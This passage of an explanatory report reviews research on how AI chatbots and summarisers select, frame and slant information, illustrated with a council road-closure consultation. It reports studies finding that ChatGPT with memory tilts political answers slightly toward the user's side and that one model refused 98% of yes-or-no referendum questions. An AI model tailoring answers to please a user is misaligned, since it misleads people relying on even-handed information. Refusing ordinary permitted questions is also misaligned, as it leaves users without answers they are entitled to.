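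The same caution applies to state-controlled media. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, found such outlets cited in 35% of chatbot answers to foreign-policy questions. The share was 51% for ChatGPT. Some of those citations may only document a government's position. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots and ordinary search engines cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the test set different standards for each. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page offered false information.

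Good sources do not guarantee an accurate answer. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models current in May 2026 on 3,135 political and news questions. LLM graders calibrated against experts scored the sources and checked the claims.

| Model | Source quality (0–100) | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
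| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% | 17.0 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% | 11.5 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% | 13.9 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% | 19.0 | 3.6% |

Claude's sources scored highest, but about four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. This is partly because its answers made more claims than GPT-5.5's, but its error rate per claim was also about five times as high. The exact rates are uncertain because the grader rejected some claims that experts accepted, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other. The source score depends on the type of source, such as an official record or a blog, and on whether a state controls it. It does not measure whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, or whether the sources together cover the dispute.

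Users don't seem to correct for any of this. In 1,534 comparisons where people chose between two answers that both cited news, Yang found no significant link between their choice and the outlets' political lean or quality.

### How early results steer a longer search

Research agents, which search in several rounds before writing a report, can compound a lopsided start. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this by giving each document a score *Y* between −1 and 1 for how strongly it supports one side or the other. For a fixed pool of *N* documents, the direction of the evidence is the average score:

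θ\* = (1/*N*) × (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*_N)

In the consultation, a supporter's response could count as 1, an opponent's as −1 and a request for a part-time closure as 0. The average is then (60 − 30)/100, or 0.3. A system that reads only 20 supporters' responses gets an average of 1. The average for the town is −0.1, which a system can't find by searching the responses.

Xiao and colleagues ran a public research agent on 36 debate questions. For each question they changed only the order of the documents, listing either the supporting or the opposing ones first. After the agent had read two documents, the average stance of those two differed in direction from that of the full pool in 49% of runs. The early documents also affected what the agent searched for next. Each pair of runs began with the same query, but by the fourth round 64% of the pairs were using different queries.

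The researchers deliberately made the rankings lopsided, and two documents is very few, so 49% is not an error rate for ordinary reports. But the experiment shows that an agent can report faithfully on everything it read and still contradict the available evidence, a problem that checking the citations would not reveal.

A developer can record every query, list of results and page the agent opened. Readers usually see only the pages it cited, so they cannot distinguish a page the agent read and rejected from one it never found. Even a complete record would not let anyone calculate θ\* on the open web, because nobody has a list of all the relevant documents.

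### What the model takes from the documents it reads

A document given to a model can have no effect on the report, so supplying more material does not mean that more of it will influence the result. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study of opinion summaries described earlier, gave 18 models between 10 and 300 responses at a time. The summaries improved up to about 100 responses and then levelled off.

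Summaries are particularly likely to underrepresent unusual reasons. The researchers used software to find people who shared a common position but argued for it in a rare way, such as someone who liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries represented unusual opinions on tariffs about 0.03 less well than other opinions. The people with unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10% with those who described their own views as different from most Americans'.

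A summary of the consultation could therefore get the 60, 30 and 10 right and still omit something important. For example, one supporter might mention in passing that a bridge on the diversion route has cracks. The remark would be unlike anything else in the responses, and leaving it out would change none of the totals. Models may also give too much weight to the start of a long document, so they could be more likely to omit a remark near the end.

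The council can measure such losses by having staff list the distinct points in a sample of responses and check which ones appear in the summary. A councillor would have to read the responses to do the same, and the summary was meant to save them that work.

### Why a summary needs a purpose

Even a model that read everything perfectly would have to leave most of it out. If the 100 responses average 80 words each, they total 8,000 words, and a 300-word summary has room for less than 4% of that. If the responses make 40 distinct points and each takes 15 words to state, only 20 will fit. There are about 138 billion ways to choose those 20, and any of them could produce a summary in which every sentence is true.

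Choosing what to include in a summary requires ranking the points by their value to the reader. The best summary is the set of points with the highest total value that fits the word limit. The responses determine how many words each point needs, but not its value. A point's value depends on what the reader has to decide, and is higher if the point could change that decision.

Ranking points by how many people made them does not avoid this judgement, because choosing that order means assuming that the reader wants to know what people said most often. It also puts the cracked bridge last.

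The following two summaries draw on the same 100 responses. One is for a traffic engineer who has to design the closure:

> Eleven respondents expect traffic to move to Mill Lane, where two say lorries already mount the kerb. Twenty-two describe speeding past the school before 9 am. One reports cracks in the bridge on the diversion route. Two wheelchair users need to reach the doctor's surgery by car.

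The other is for a councillor who has to vote on it:

> Of the 100 people who chose to respond, 60 support the closure, 30 oppose it and 10 want it part-time. Supporters mainly want a safer walk to school. Opponents mainly fear longer journeys and lost trade. Two wheelchair users say they could no longer reach their doctor.

The engineer's version omits the level of support because it doesn't affect whether lorries can get round a corner. The councillor's version omits the bridge because the engineer will presumably deal with it. Each selection is reasonable for its intended reader but could mislead the other. Three of the four sentences in the engineer's version describe difficulties with the plan, so a councillor who read it might think that most respondents opposed the plan.

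A purpose can also serve as an excuse for omissions. A campaigner might leave out the opponents' arguments and say that the summary's purpose is to get the road closed. That purpose fixes the conclusion in advance, unlike the engineer's, which determines which questions the summary should answer. The two kinds of purpose can be hard to tell apart, since a council officer who favours the closure could choose questions that suit it.

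### When the system infers what the reader wants

Many people ask for a summary without saying what it is for, so the system has to guess. Some chatbots now base the guess partly on earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), examines how this affects political answers. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. A browser extension sent ChatGPT questions from each person's account about candidates, government policy, voting advice and local election news.

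The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The repeats show how much answers differ by chance. Two LLM graders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The graders were not told which answers drew on memory.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's side by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings are spread. In a separate comparison, two answers differed more when one was written with memory and the other without than when both were written without it. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

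These are small effects. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations means an answer with memory leans further towards the user's side than one without it about 53% of the time, instead of 50%. ChatGPT also made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

CITP found no substantial differences in the answers' sources or tone, so the shift seems to lie in what they emphasised. Citation audits like those above would therefore probably miss it, as would users, who see only the answer written for them. Part of the shift may come from ChatGPT giving more space to subjects that a user has asked about before. That would resemble the difference between the engineer's and councillor's summaries, except that here the user has not stated a purpose and may not know that the system has inferred one. The analysis is preliminary, and the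 researchers warn that the numbers may change as they refine their methods and data.

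## Framing: how the same facts can be presented to different effect

Framing is the use of wording, order, attribution and implied cause to make one reading of the selected facts stand out. Even after a system has chosen facts that do not favour either side, its wording can. "Sixty of the 100 respondents support the closure" and "Forty of the 100 respondents do not support the closure" report the same result, but the first sounds better for the council's plan.

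### Two definitions of a frame

The best-known demonstration of framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981). *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* asked students to imagine a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read the outcomes as lives saved, and another as deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
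|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 are saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

Both rows offer the same certain option and the same gamble. If 200 of the 600 people at risk are saved, 400 die. Yet support for the certain option was 50 percentage points lower when the students read about deaths.

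Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the certain option attractive. Losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which makes the gamble attractive. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

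In their terminology, a "decision frame" is the decision-maker's own conception of the options, the outcomes and how likely each outcome is. It depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the person's norms, habits and character. Robert Entman, a communication scholar, instead treated framing as something a text does. In his 1993 definition, which *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes, a text frames its subject by selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them prominent, to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy.

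A summary of the consultation could do all four by presenting speeding outside the school as the problem, drivers taking a short cut as the cause, the danger to children as unacceptable and the closure as the remedy. Another could start from struggling shops and end by recommending that the road stay open. Entman's definition of framing includes the choice of facts, which this report calls "selection". Framing and selection are hard to separate in a short text, because a one-sentence summary that stresses one reason usually has no room for another.

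### Equivalent wordings and differences of emphasis

Two wordings are logically equivalent if each follows from the other. If there were 100 responses, "60 support the closure" implies "40 do not", and vice versa. A reader who reacts differently to the two sentences is reacting to the wording, because both give the same information.

Most framing in summaries is looser than this. "Supporters want a safer walk to school" and "Opponents fear longer journeys" are both true of the consultation, but neither follows from the other. Councillors who each read only one of these statements learn different things, and may reasonably reach different conclusions. The disease problem shows that wording alone can change a choice, but not that everyone swayed by a difference in emphasis has made a mistake.

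The fix also differs. A writer can neutralise an equivalent pair by giving both halves, as in "60 support the closure and 40 do not". Emphasis has no such fix, because there is no fixed list of the other things the summary could have stressed.

LLMs are sensitive to framing too, so the wording of a request can affect the answer. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tested eight small and medium-sized open models on questions about social stereotypes. Each question described two people but gave too little information to choose between them, so the right answer was "unknown". The models' measured bias was on average twice as large when the question was negative (who is bad at something) as when it was neutral or positive. Negative wording is not always riskier, though, because all eight models did worse with positive wording on a second set of questions, which tested whether they would go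 along with harmful requests. Neither test involved summarising, so the results are only indirect evidence about cases such as the council officer's request for residents' "main concerns".

### Two accurate summaries of the consultation

The following sentences both describe the 100 responses correctly:

> A clear majority of respondents back the closure, mainly because they want children to be able to walk to school safely.

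> Four in ten respondents stopped short of backing the closure, with opponents warning of longer journeys and lost trade.

A councillor who read only the first would probably expect the closure to be popular, and one who read only the second would expect trouble. Several small choices produce the contrast.

| Choice | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Number reported | The 60 who support the closure | The 40 who do not |
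| The ten who want a part-time closure | Not mentioned | Grouped with opponents |
| Reasons given | Supporters' only | Opponents' only |
| Loaded wording | "Clear majority" makes the result sound settled | "Warning" suggests that the danger is real |

How the responses are grouped may matter most. The ten people who want a part-time closure do not support the full closure, so the second sentence correctly counts them among the 40. But a third summary could use the same responses to report, just as accurately, that 70 of the 100 respondents want the road closed at least some of the time.

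The sentence "Of 100 respondents, 60 supported the closure, 30 opposed it and 10 wanted it part-time" is almost free of framing. It uses plain verbs, gives every group its own number and offers no reasons. But it still puts the supporters first, and it describes the plan as closing a road to cars, while a supporter might call it opening a street to pedestrians. It also presents the number of people on each side as the main finding of the consultation, while one of the wheelchair users might say that who would lose access to a doctor matters more.

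If a frame is anything that makes one aspect of a subject stand out, then every sentence has one, because something has to come first. But some sentences are more slanted than others. The sentence with three numbers leaves readers free to ask about reasons, while "opponents warning of lost trade" already suggests one. They also differ on Stray's test of approval from both sides. Supporters and opponents could probably both accept the numbers, but each side would object to one of the two summaries above.

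### Measuring how often summaries are framed

Researchers who measure framing need a definition that excludes some texts. In *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025, revised 2026), Pastorino and Moosavi count a summary as framed if it presents the article through an identifiable "interpretive lens". The lens may be evaluative wording, selective emphasis, an implied cause or an assignment of blame. A summary that conveys the core event without such a lens counts as not framed.

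In one of their examples, a BBC article reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The human-written summary repeated this and attributed it to a study. A system's summary said the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both summaries may be compatible with the facts, but the wording of the second also encourages a particular reaction to them.

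The benchmark contains 15,499 summaries, each covering one BBC news story, written by 27 systems ranging from early models such as GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude 3. Three LLMs graded each summary as framed or not framed, and the majority verdict was used. To check these grades, an expert in framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. Agreement between the experts and the LLMs was moderate to good (a kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

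Of the summaries that the graders flagged as framed, the experts agreed about 77.8%. Of those the graders did not flag, the experts considered 16.3% framed. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore count each flagged summary as 0.778 of a framed text and each unflagged one as 0.163. If the graders flag a share *f* of a system's summaries, the corrected framing rate is

rate = 0.778 × *f* + 0.163 × (1 − *f*)

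If the graders flag half of a system's summaries, the formula gives 0.389 + 0.0815, or about 47%. The corrected rate always falls between 16.3% and 77.8%, so a system that framed nothing and was never flagged would still get 16.3%. The formula also shrinks differences between systems, so a gap of 10 percentage points in flagged summaries becomes a gap of about 6.

A flag is also not equally reliable for every system because, as with risk scores, its reliability depends on the base rate. Suppose graders flag 80% of framed texts and mistakenly flag 20% of the others. If half of all texts are framed, then 80% of the flagged texts and 20% of the unflagged ones are framed, which is close to the figures in the study. If one system frames only 20% of its summaries, the graders would flag 32% of them, and a correction based on the average system would give an estimate of 39%, nearly twice the true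 rate. The correction therefore makes unusual systems look more typical than they are.

With those reservations, human-written summaries of political news had a corrected framing rate of about 53%, the highest of any topic, and nearly all of the larger models exceeded it. For health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. But the experts checked only machine-written summaries, so the comparison assumes that the graders make the same mistakes with human writing.

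Smaller models often had lower framing rates than people, which may only mean that their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Size does not seem to be the main cause of framing. Within families of related models, the larger versions framed slightly less often, and models trained further on BBC summaries had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the versions without this training. Framed texts were also longer, at 147 words on average against 83 for the rest, although length explained only a small part of the difference.

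A framing rate does not measure the direction of the framing. A system that framed half of its political summaries in favour of the government and half against it would have a rate of 100%. The rate also does not distinguish frames the system added from frames already in the source. If the BBC's article used the word "scandal", a summary that kept the word would be faithful to its source and would still count as framed.

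### Changes of sentiment and emphasis

Comparing each summary with its source avoids that last problem. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gave four models 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN. Another LLM classified every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The framing score is the share of summaries whose class differs from that of the source:

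φ = (1/*n*) × Σ 𝟙(*f*_source ≠ *f*_summary)

Here *n* is the number of summaries, *f* is the sentiment class, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score averaged 21.86% across the models and the two kinds of text.

A second score measures whether a summary leans on the start of its source. Software divides the source into three equal parts and calculates how similar in meaning the summary is to the beginning (*s*_b) and to the middle (*s*_m), where 1 is the highest possible similarity. The score is the share of summaries that are closer to the beginning by more than 0.05:

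ψ = (1/*n*) × Σ 𝟙(*s*_b > *s*_m + 0.05)

This applied to 5.94% of summaries. The formula ignores the final third of the source, and a reviewer of the paper objected that the threshold of 0.05 was arbitrary. The beginning of a source may also deserve more attention. The editor handling the reviews pointed out that summarising interviews would be pointless if every part mattered equally.

Summaries can change the sentiment of a text without being biased towards one sentiment. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16% of the review summaries changed sentiment class, but 7.9% became more positive and 8.1% more negative, so the changes almost cancelled out. For the interviews, 14.2% became more positive and 10.6% more negative. Nearly all of these changes were to or from neutral, rather than between positive and negative.

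Some of the changes may not be mistakes. In one example, a customer begins by calling a tablet fun and useful, then lists its faults, says "I am disappointed" and decides to return it. The grader classed the review as neutral and the summary, which ends with the return, as negative. A reader might well think the summary reflects the review more accurately than the grader's neutral label does. Many texts mix praise and criticism, and a single label cannot describe them properly.

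Sentiment is also only one part of framing. A summary can keep its source's emotional tone and still change who gets the blame, whose reasons come first or which remedy seems natural. For example, "70 people want the road closed at least some of the time" and "40 do not support the full closure" could both count as neutral in tone.

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing these effects, and none worked for every model and problem. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on the product reviews. "Coverage" is the summary's average similarity to the three parts of the source.

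| Method | Coverage | Leaned on the start | Changed sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Summarise each third separately at equal length | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Tell the model to be an unbiased summariser | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

Making negative words less likely reduced changes of sentiment by only 0.9 percentage points, and it more than doubled the share of summaries that relied heavily on the start of the source text. It would also tend to soften summaries of reviews that were rightly negative. Asking for an unbiased summary made both scores worse on the reviews, but on the interviews it slightly reduced changes of sentiment, from 21.9% to 21.0%.

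The models in this study and in Pastorino and Moosavi's benchmark have been superseded, so the percentages do not describe current products. Newer models are not necessarily better by these measures. At a reviewer's request, Alessa and colleagues added Qwen3 4B, which changed the sentiment of 45.9% of the interviews, and Gemma 3 27B, which changed it in 41.9%. These results raised the averages in the revised paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, to 26.42% for changing sentiment and 10.12% for relying on the start of the text.

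### A pull towards the centre

Changes in wording matter more politically if they tend to go in one direction. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, on 1,000 US news articles already labelled left, centre or right. Each model summarised every article four times, with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning once each. Gemini 3 Pro then graded the political position of every summary.

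| Model | Left-leaning request graded left | Centrist request graded centre | Right-leaning request graded right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 95% | 32% |

When a summary missed its intended position, it was usually centrist and rarely on the opposite side. Summaries meant to lean right missed more often than those meant to lean left, and the smaller open models succeeded in producing a right-leaning summary at most 17% of the time. When the models in the table were told to be faithful, their summaries' grades matched the article's label only 41% to 44% of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

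Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training may cause the pull towards the centre, but they did not test this. Part of the pattern could also come from the grader, Gemini 3 Pro. In a separate test on 12,000 articles, it agreed only weakly with the existing labels and, like the other commercial models, chose "centre" too often. A grader that does this will label some summaries centrist that a different grader would not. Kennedy and colleagues accept that their results hold only relative to this grader.

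The largest study of products in use found a similar tendency. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 US outlets, made with the summarising features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. The summary was less slanted than the article for about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and 95% of neutral articles received a neutral summary. The summaries also toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it.

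A neutral summary of a partisan article suits readers who want calmer coverage, but it is unfaithful to the article because it doesn't show how strongly the writer felt.

The toning down was also uneven. The browsers made 41.2% of pro-Republican articles more neutral, but only 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. The rates for pro- and anti-Democratic articles were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. The sample had 4,203 anti-Republican articles and 835 pro-Republican ones, a ratio of about 5 to 1. If we assume that each softened article became neutral, and ignore the few neutral articles whose summaries took a side, the ratio among the summaries would be about 6.6 to 1. Both kinds of slant became less common, but the balance between them shifted against Republicans.

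Xia and colleagues think the asymmetry may reflect differences in how the articles express their positions. For instance, a summariser can easily drop an admiring adjective, but not a court ruling against a politician when the article is about that ruling. Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, but Chrome and Comet showed no significant difference between the two.

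### A lean towards one side

A different method found a lean in ordinary summaries. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 news articles from 2019 to 2024 about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, all now superseded, wrote three summaries of each article: a default one, one from a Democratic viewpoint and one from a Republican viewpoint. A program then tried to tell the default summaries from each partisan set. The easier this is, the more the two sets differ. The researchers' Polarization Index is

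*P* = diff(Democratic, default) − diff(Republican, default)

If the program distinguished the default summaries from the Democratic ones 80% of the time and from the Republican ones 84% of the time, *P* would be −4 percentage points. A negative *P* means the default summaries are more like the Democratic ones. The average was negative on all five issues, from −2.05 for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63 for guns. The most extreme result for any model was −9.49, also on guns. In one example, a default summary of an article about hoax calls reporting school shootings went on to call for stricter gun laws.

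The index measures relative distance, so it depends on how each model represents the two parties. On a line where −1 is far left, 0 is the centre and 1 is far right, a model might write its Democratic summaries at −0.5, its Republican ones at 0.8 and its default ones at 0. The default summaries would be closer to the Democratic ones, so *P* would probably be negative, even though the imbalance comes only from the exaggerated Republican summaries. Kennedy and colleagues avoid this by having a grader place each summary on a common scale, but their result then depends on where the grader puts the centre.

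The two findings can both be true, because a summary may be close enough to the middle for a grader with three labels to call it centrist and still share more of its vocabulary with one party than with the other. There is some tension between them, though. In the later study, models asked for right-leaning summaries often produced centrist ones, which would make Republican summaries harder to tell from default ones and push *P* upwards. The studies used different models, so the findings do not contradict each other, but the lean found in older models may not persist in newer ones. Tests of chatbots' answers to political questions raise similar difficulties.

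### Do slanted summaries change readers' minds?

None of these measurements shows whether framing affects anyone. The most direct evidence comes from *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone assigned the same topic saw the same 12 results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of the results, which mentioned only the benefits or only the harms, while the control group saw no summary.

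Everything in the summaries was already on the page, so the experiment tests emphasis more than information. Participants rated the subject on scales from 1 to 6, for instance from harmful to beneficial. The effect sizes below are differences from the control group in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and positive numbers mean a more favourable view.

| Outcome | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
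|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the subject | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use or consume it | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Views on policy | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Researchers usually call effects of this size small. On the original scale, the two summaries moved attitudes about 0.4 points in opposite directions. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the benefits-only summary would have a more favourable view than a randomly chosen reader of the harms-only summary about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries had no effect. The position of a summary on the page mattered less than its content. Moving the harms-only summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, but position had no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

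Benefits-only summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the subject and on people who trusted AI more. Xu and colleagues measured attitudes straight after participants saw the page, and participants could not click on the results, so the experiment does not show how long the effects last or whether reading the sources would weaken them. The summaries were also completely one-sided, so the milder slant in the browser study would presumably have less effect, but Xia and colleagues did not test its effect on readers.

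The team behind the sentiment scores found a much larger effect in a small experiment. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original product reviews or LLM summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. The researchers deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive, so the result shows how much a badly distorted summary can sway readers, rather than a typical one. The participants also didn't have to spend any money.

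Conversation with a slanted model can also change political opinions. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports that participants tended to adopt the views of a partisan model even when those views went against their own party. The finding may not apply to summaries, which offer fewer opportunities to persuade than a conversation does.

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether less slanted wording makes people more open to a text. They had an LLM rewrite opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. In the first of two experiments, the LLM replaced emotive words with milder ones, and 179 Republicans rated a mix of original and rewritten headlines. The milder words made no difference to how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or to the readers' willingness to consider the viewpoint. In the second experiment, the LLM reframed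 the issue itself, and conservatives' ratings rose on all three measures without a backlash among liberals.

If the same is true of summaries, replacing "warning of lost trade" with "mentioning lost trade" may achieve little for a councillor who already distrusts the text. Changing which problem the sentence is about may achieve more. But the ratings measure how readers received a headline, and a headline can become more acceptable to them by moving further from what its author meant.

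Feroz and Kunst also ran both experiments on simulated readers by giving six LLMs the participants' demographic details and asking them to answer as those people would. All six models predicted that the milder words would work. A developer who tested the rewrites only on simulated readers would have adopted a change that had no effect on real ones.

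## Tests of bias and why they disagree

Researchers, companies and journalists have tried to measure whether a model leans to one political side overall, and their results conflict. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a Washington Post test, found that 80% of the answers from the model behind ChatGPT presented only left-leaning arguments. Weeks later, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested an OpenAI model's writing on 107 political issues in Sweden. On 77 of them, at least half of the model's texts were neutral.

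Both results can be right, because the testers set different tasks and counted different things as bias. Most of these tests also consist of political questions, with no documents to summarise. The council may learn something from them about a model's tendencies, but not whether it will report the 60, 30 and 10 responses correctly.

### Political questionnaires

One common method is to give the model a quiz written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes the Political Compass Test, in which respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements. Their answers place them on an economic scale and a social scale.

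This kind of test counts a model as unbiased if it scores at the midpoint, but the quiz's author determines which views earn that score by choosing the statements. Suppose a quiz about transport has ten statements in favour of restricting cars, and a model agrees with the five mildest. It scores 5 out of 10, the midpoint. If the author replaces two of those five with calls to ban private cars, the same model scores 3 and appears to favour drivers.

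Some researchers use public opinion as the target instead. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compared ChatGPT with the average American and found a "concerning misalignment of values". Such a misalignment is a statistical bias relative to public opinion, which is different from a lack of neutrality. Most Americans support the death penalty, so a model that matched them would support it too, and opponents would be unlikely to call that neutral.

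Quizzes also differ from ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a statement, and their results may be unstable. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites research in which rewording the request moved Political Compass results like a "spinning arrow", but it also cites a study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation and the phrasing under 2%. If that study is typical, quizzes can rank models even when the position they give each model is doubtful.

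A quiz that forces a choice can't score a model that declines to choose. When Barmettler told models to answer yes or no to past Swiss referendum questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test, so he had to leave it out of the results. In the Post's test, Google's Gemini was the most balanced model, giving both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

### Comparison with political parties

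Comparing a model with real political parties avoids relying on a quiz's midpoint. Under this approach, a model is unbiased if it is no closer to one party than to another.

Barmettler did this for Switzerland in two ways. First, 66 models answered a 2023 election questionnaire that 184 elected members of parliament had also completed. He scored "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0, and calculated a model's agreement with a party as

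agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (*a*_model − *a*_party)² / 100²)

If a model answers "rather yes" and a party member answers "yes", their answers are 25 points apart, and their agreement on that question is 100 × (1 − 625/10,000), or about 94. If one answers "yes" and the other "no", their agreement is 0.

In the second test, leading models read official summaries of 48 national referendums and voted yes or no. Barmettler compared the votes of eight of them with the parties' recommendations. These models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

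The change from four possible answers to two may explain part of the difference. The models' training data may also have included the results of some votes. GPT-5.4 sided with the winners in 97.9% of the votes, which could reflect memorized results as much as its political position.

One model, Grok 4.20, had a strong tendency that a left-right scale would miss. It voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums, rejecting 91% of the proposals with a progressive aim and 94% of those with a conservative one. This was a tendency to vote against change rather than for a political side, but if the council asked such a model about the road, opponents of the closure would probably benefit.

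Tests based on real votes do not always place models in the political centre. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' positions with parties' votes in parliament and places the models on the centre-left on economic matters. In Spain, they agreed most with left-wing parties. Another kind of test asks chatbots whom to vote for. The most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties, according to *Researchers* (2026), a University of Copenhagen news article about a Danish study.

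### The Swedish election study

In a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, Bruinsma and colleagues wanted to use tasks closer to what people ask of a chatbot. They combined 107 propositions, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro", with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, essays and social media posts. Each request came in neutral, positive and negative versions. Six models produced 148,302 responses, of which 146,350 were usable.

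Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text on a scale from 2 ("only pro") to −2 ("only con"), with neutral or mixed texts at 0. For 97 of the propositions, the researchers also had the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, coded as −2, −1, 1 or 2. They measured the average distance between each model's score on neutral requests and each party's position, from 0 (complete agreement) to 4 (the greatest possible distance). The table shows three of the models and four of the parties, ordered from left to right.

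| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The Social Democrats were nominally the closest party to all six models, though the centre-right Moderates were almost as close to Grok. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. These results don't justify a confident claim that any model supports a party, though a small lean could still exist.

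Grok was the outlier on some issues. It scored 1.22 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. Its answers also showed more support for deporting foreigners for minor offences and more opposition to a third legal gender.

The distances are hard to interpret as a measure of neutrality. A text that takes no side scores 0, so its distance from a party's position is 1 if the position is mild and 2 if it is strong, regardless of direction. A model that wrote only neutral texts would therefore be "closest" to the party with the mildest positions.

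The models also tended to support whatever proposition they were given. When asked neutrally, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the law that lets people change their legal gender, although the two proposals have opposing aims. If a model supports both left-wing and right-wing proposals because of how the requests are worded, its overall distances will make it look more centrist than its individual texts are.

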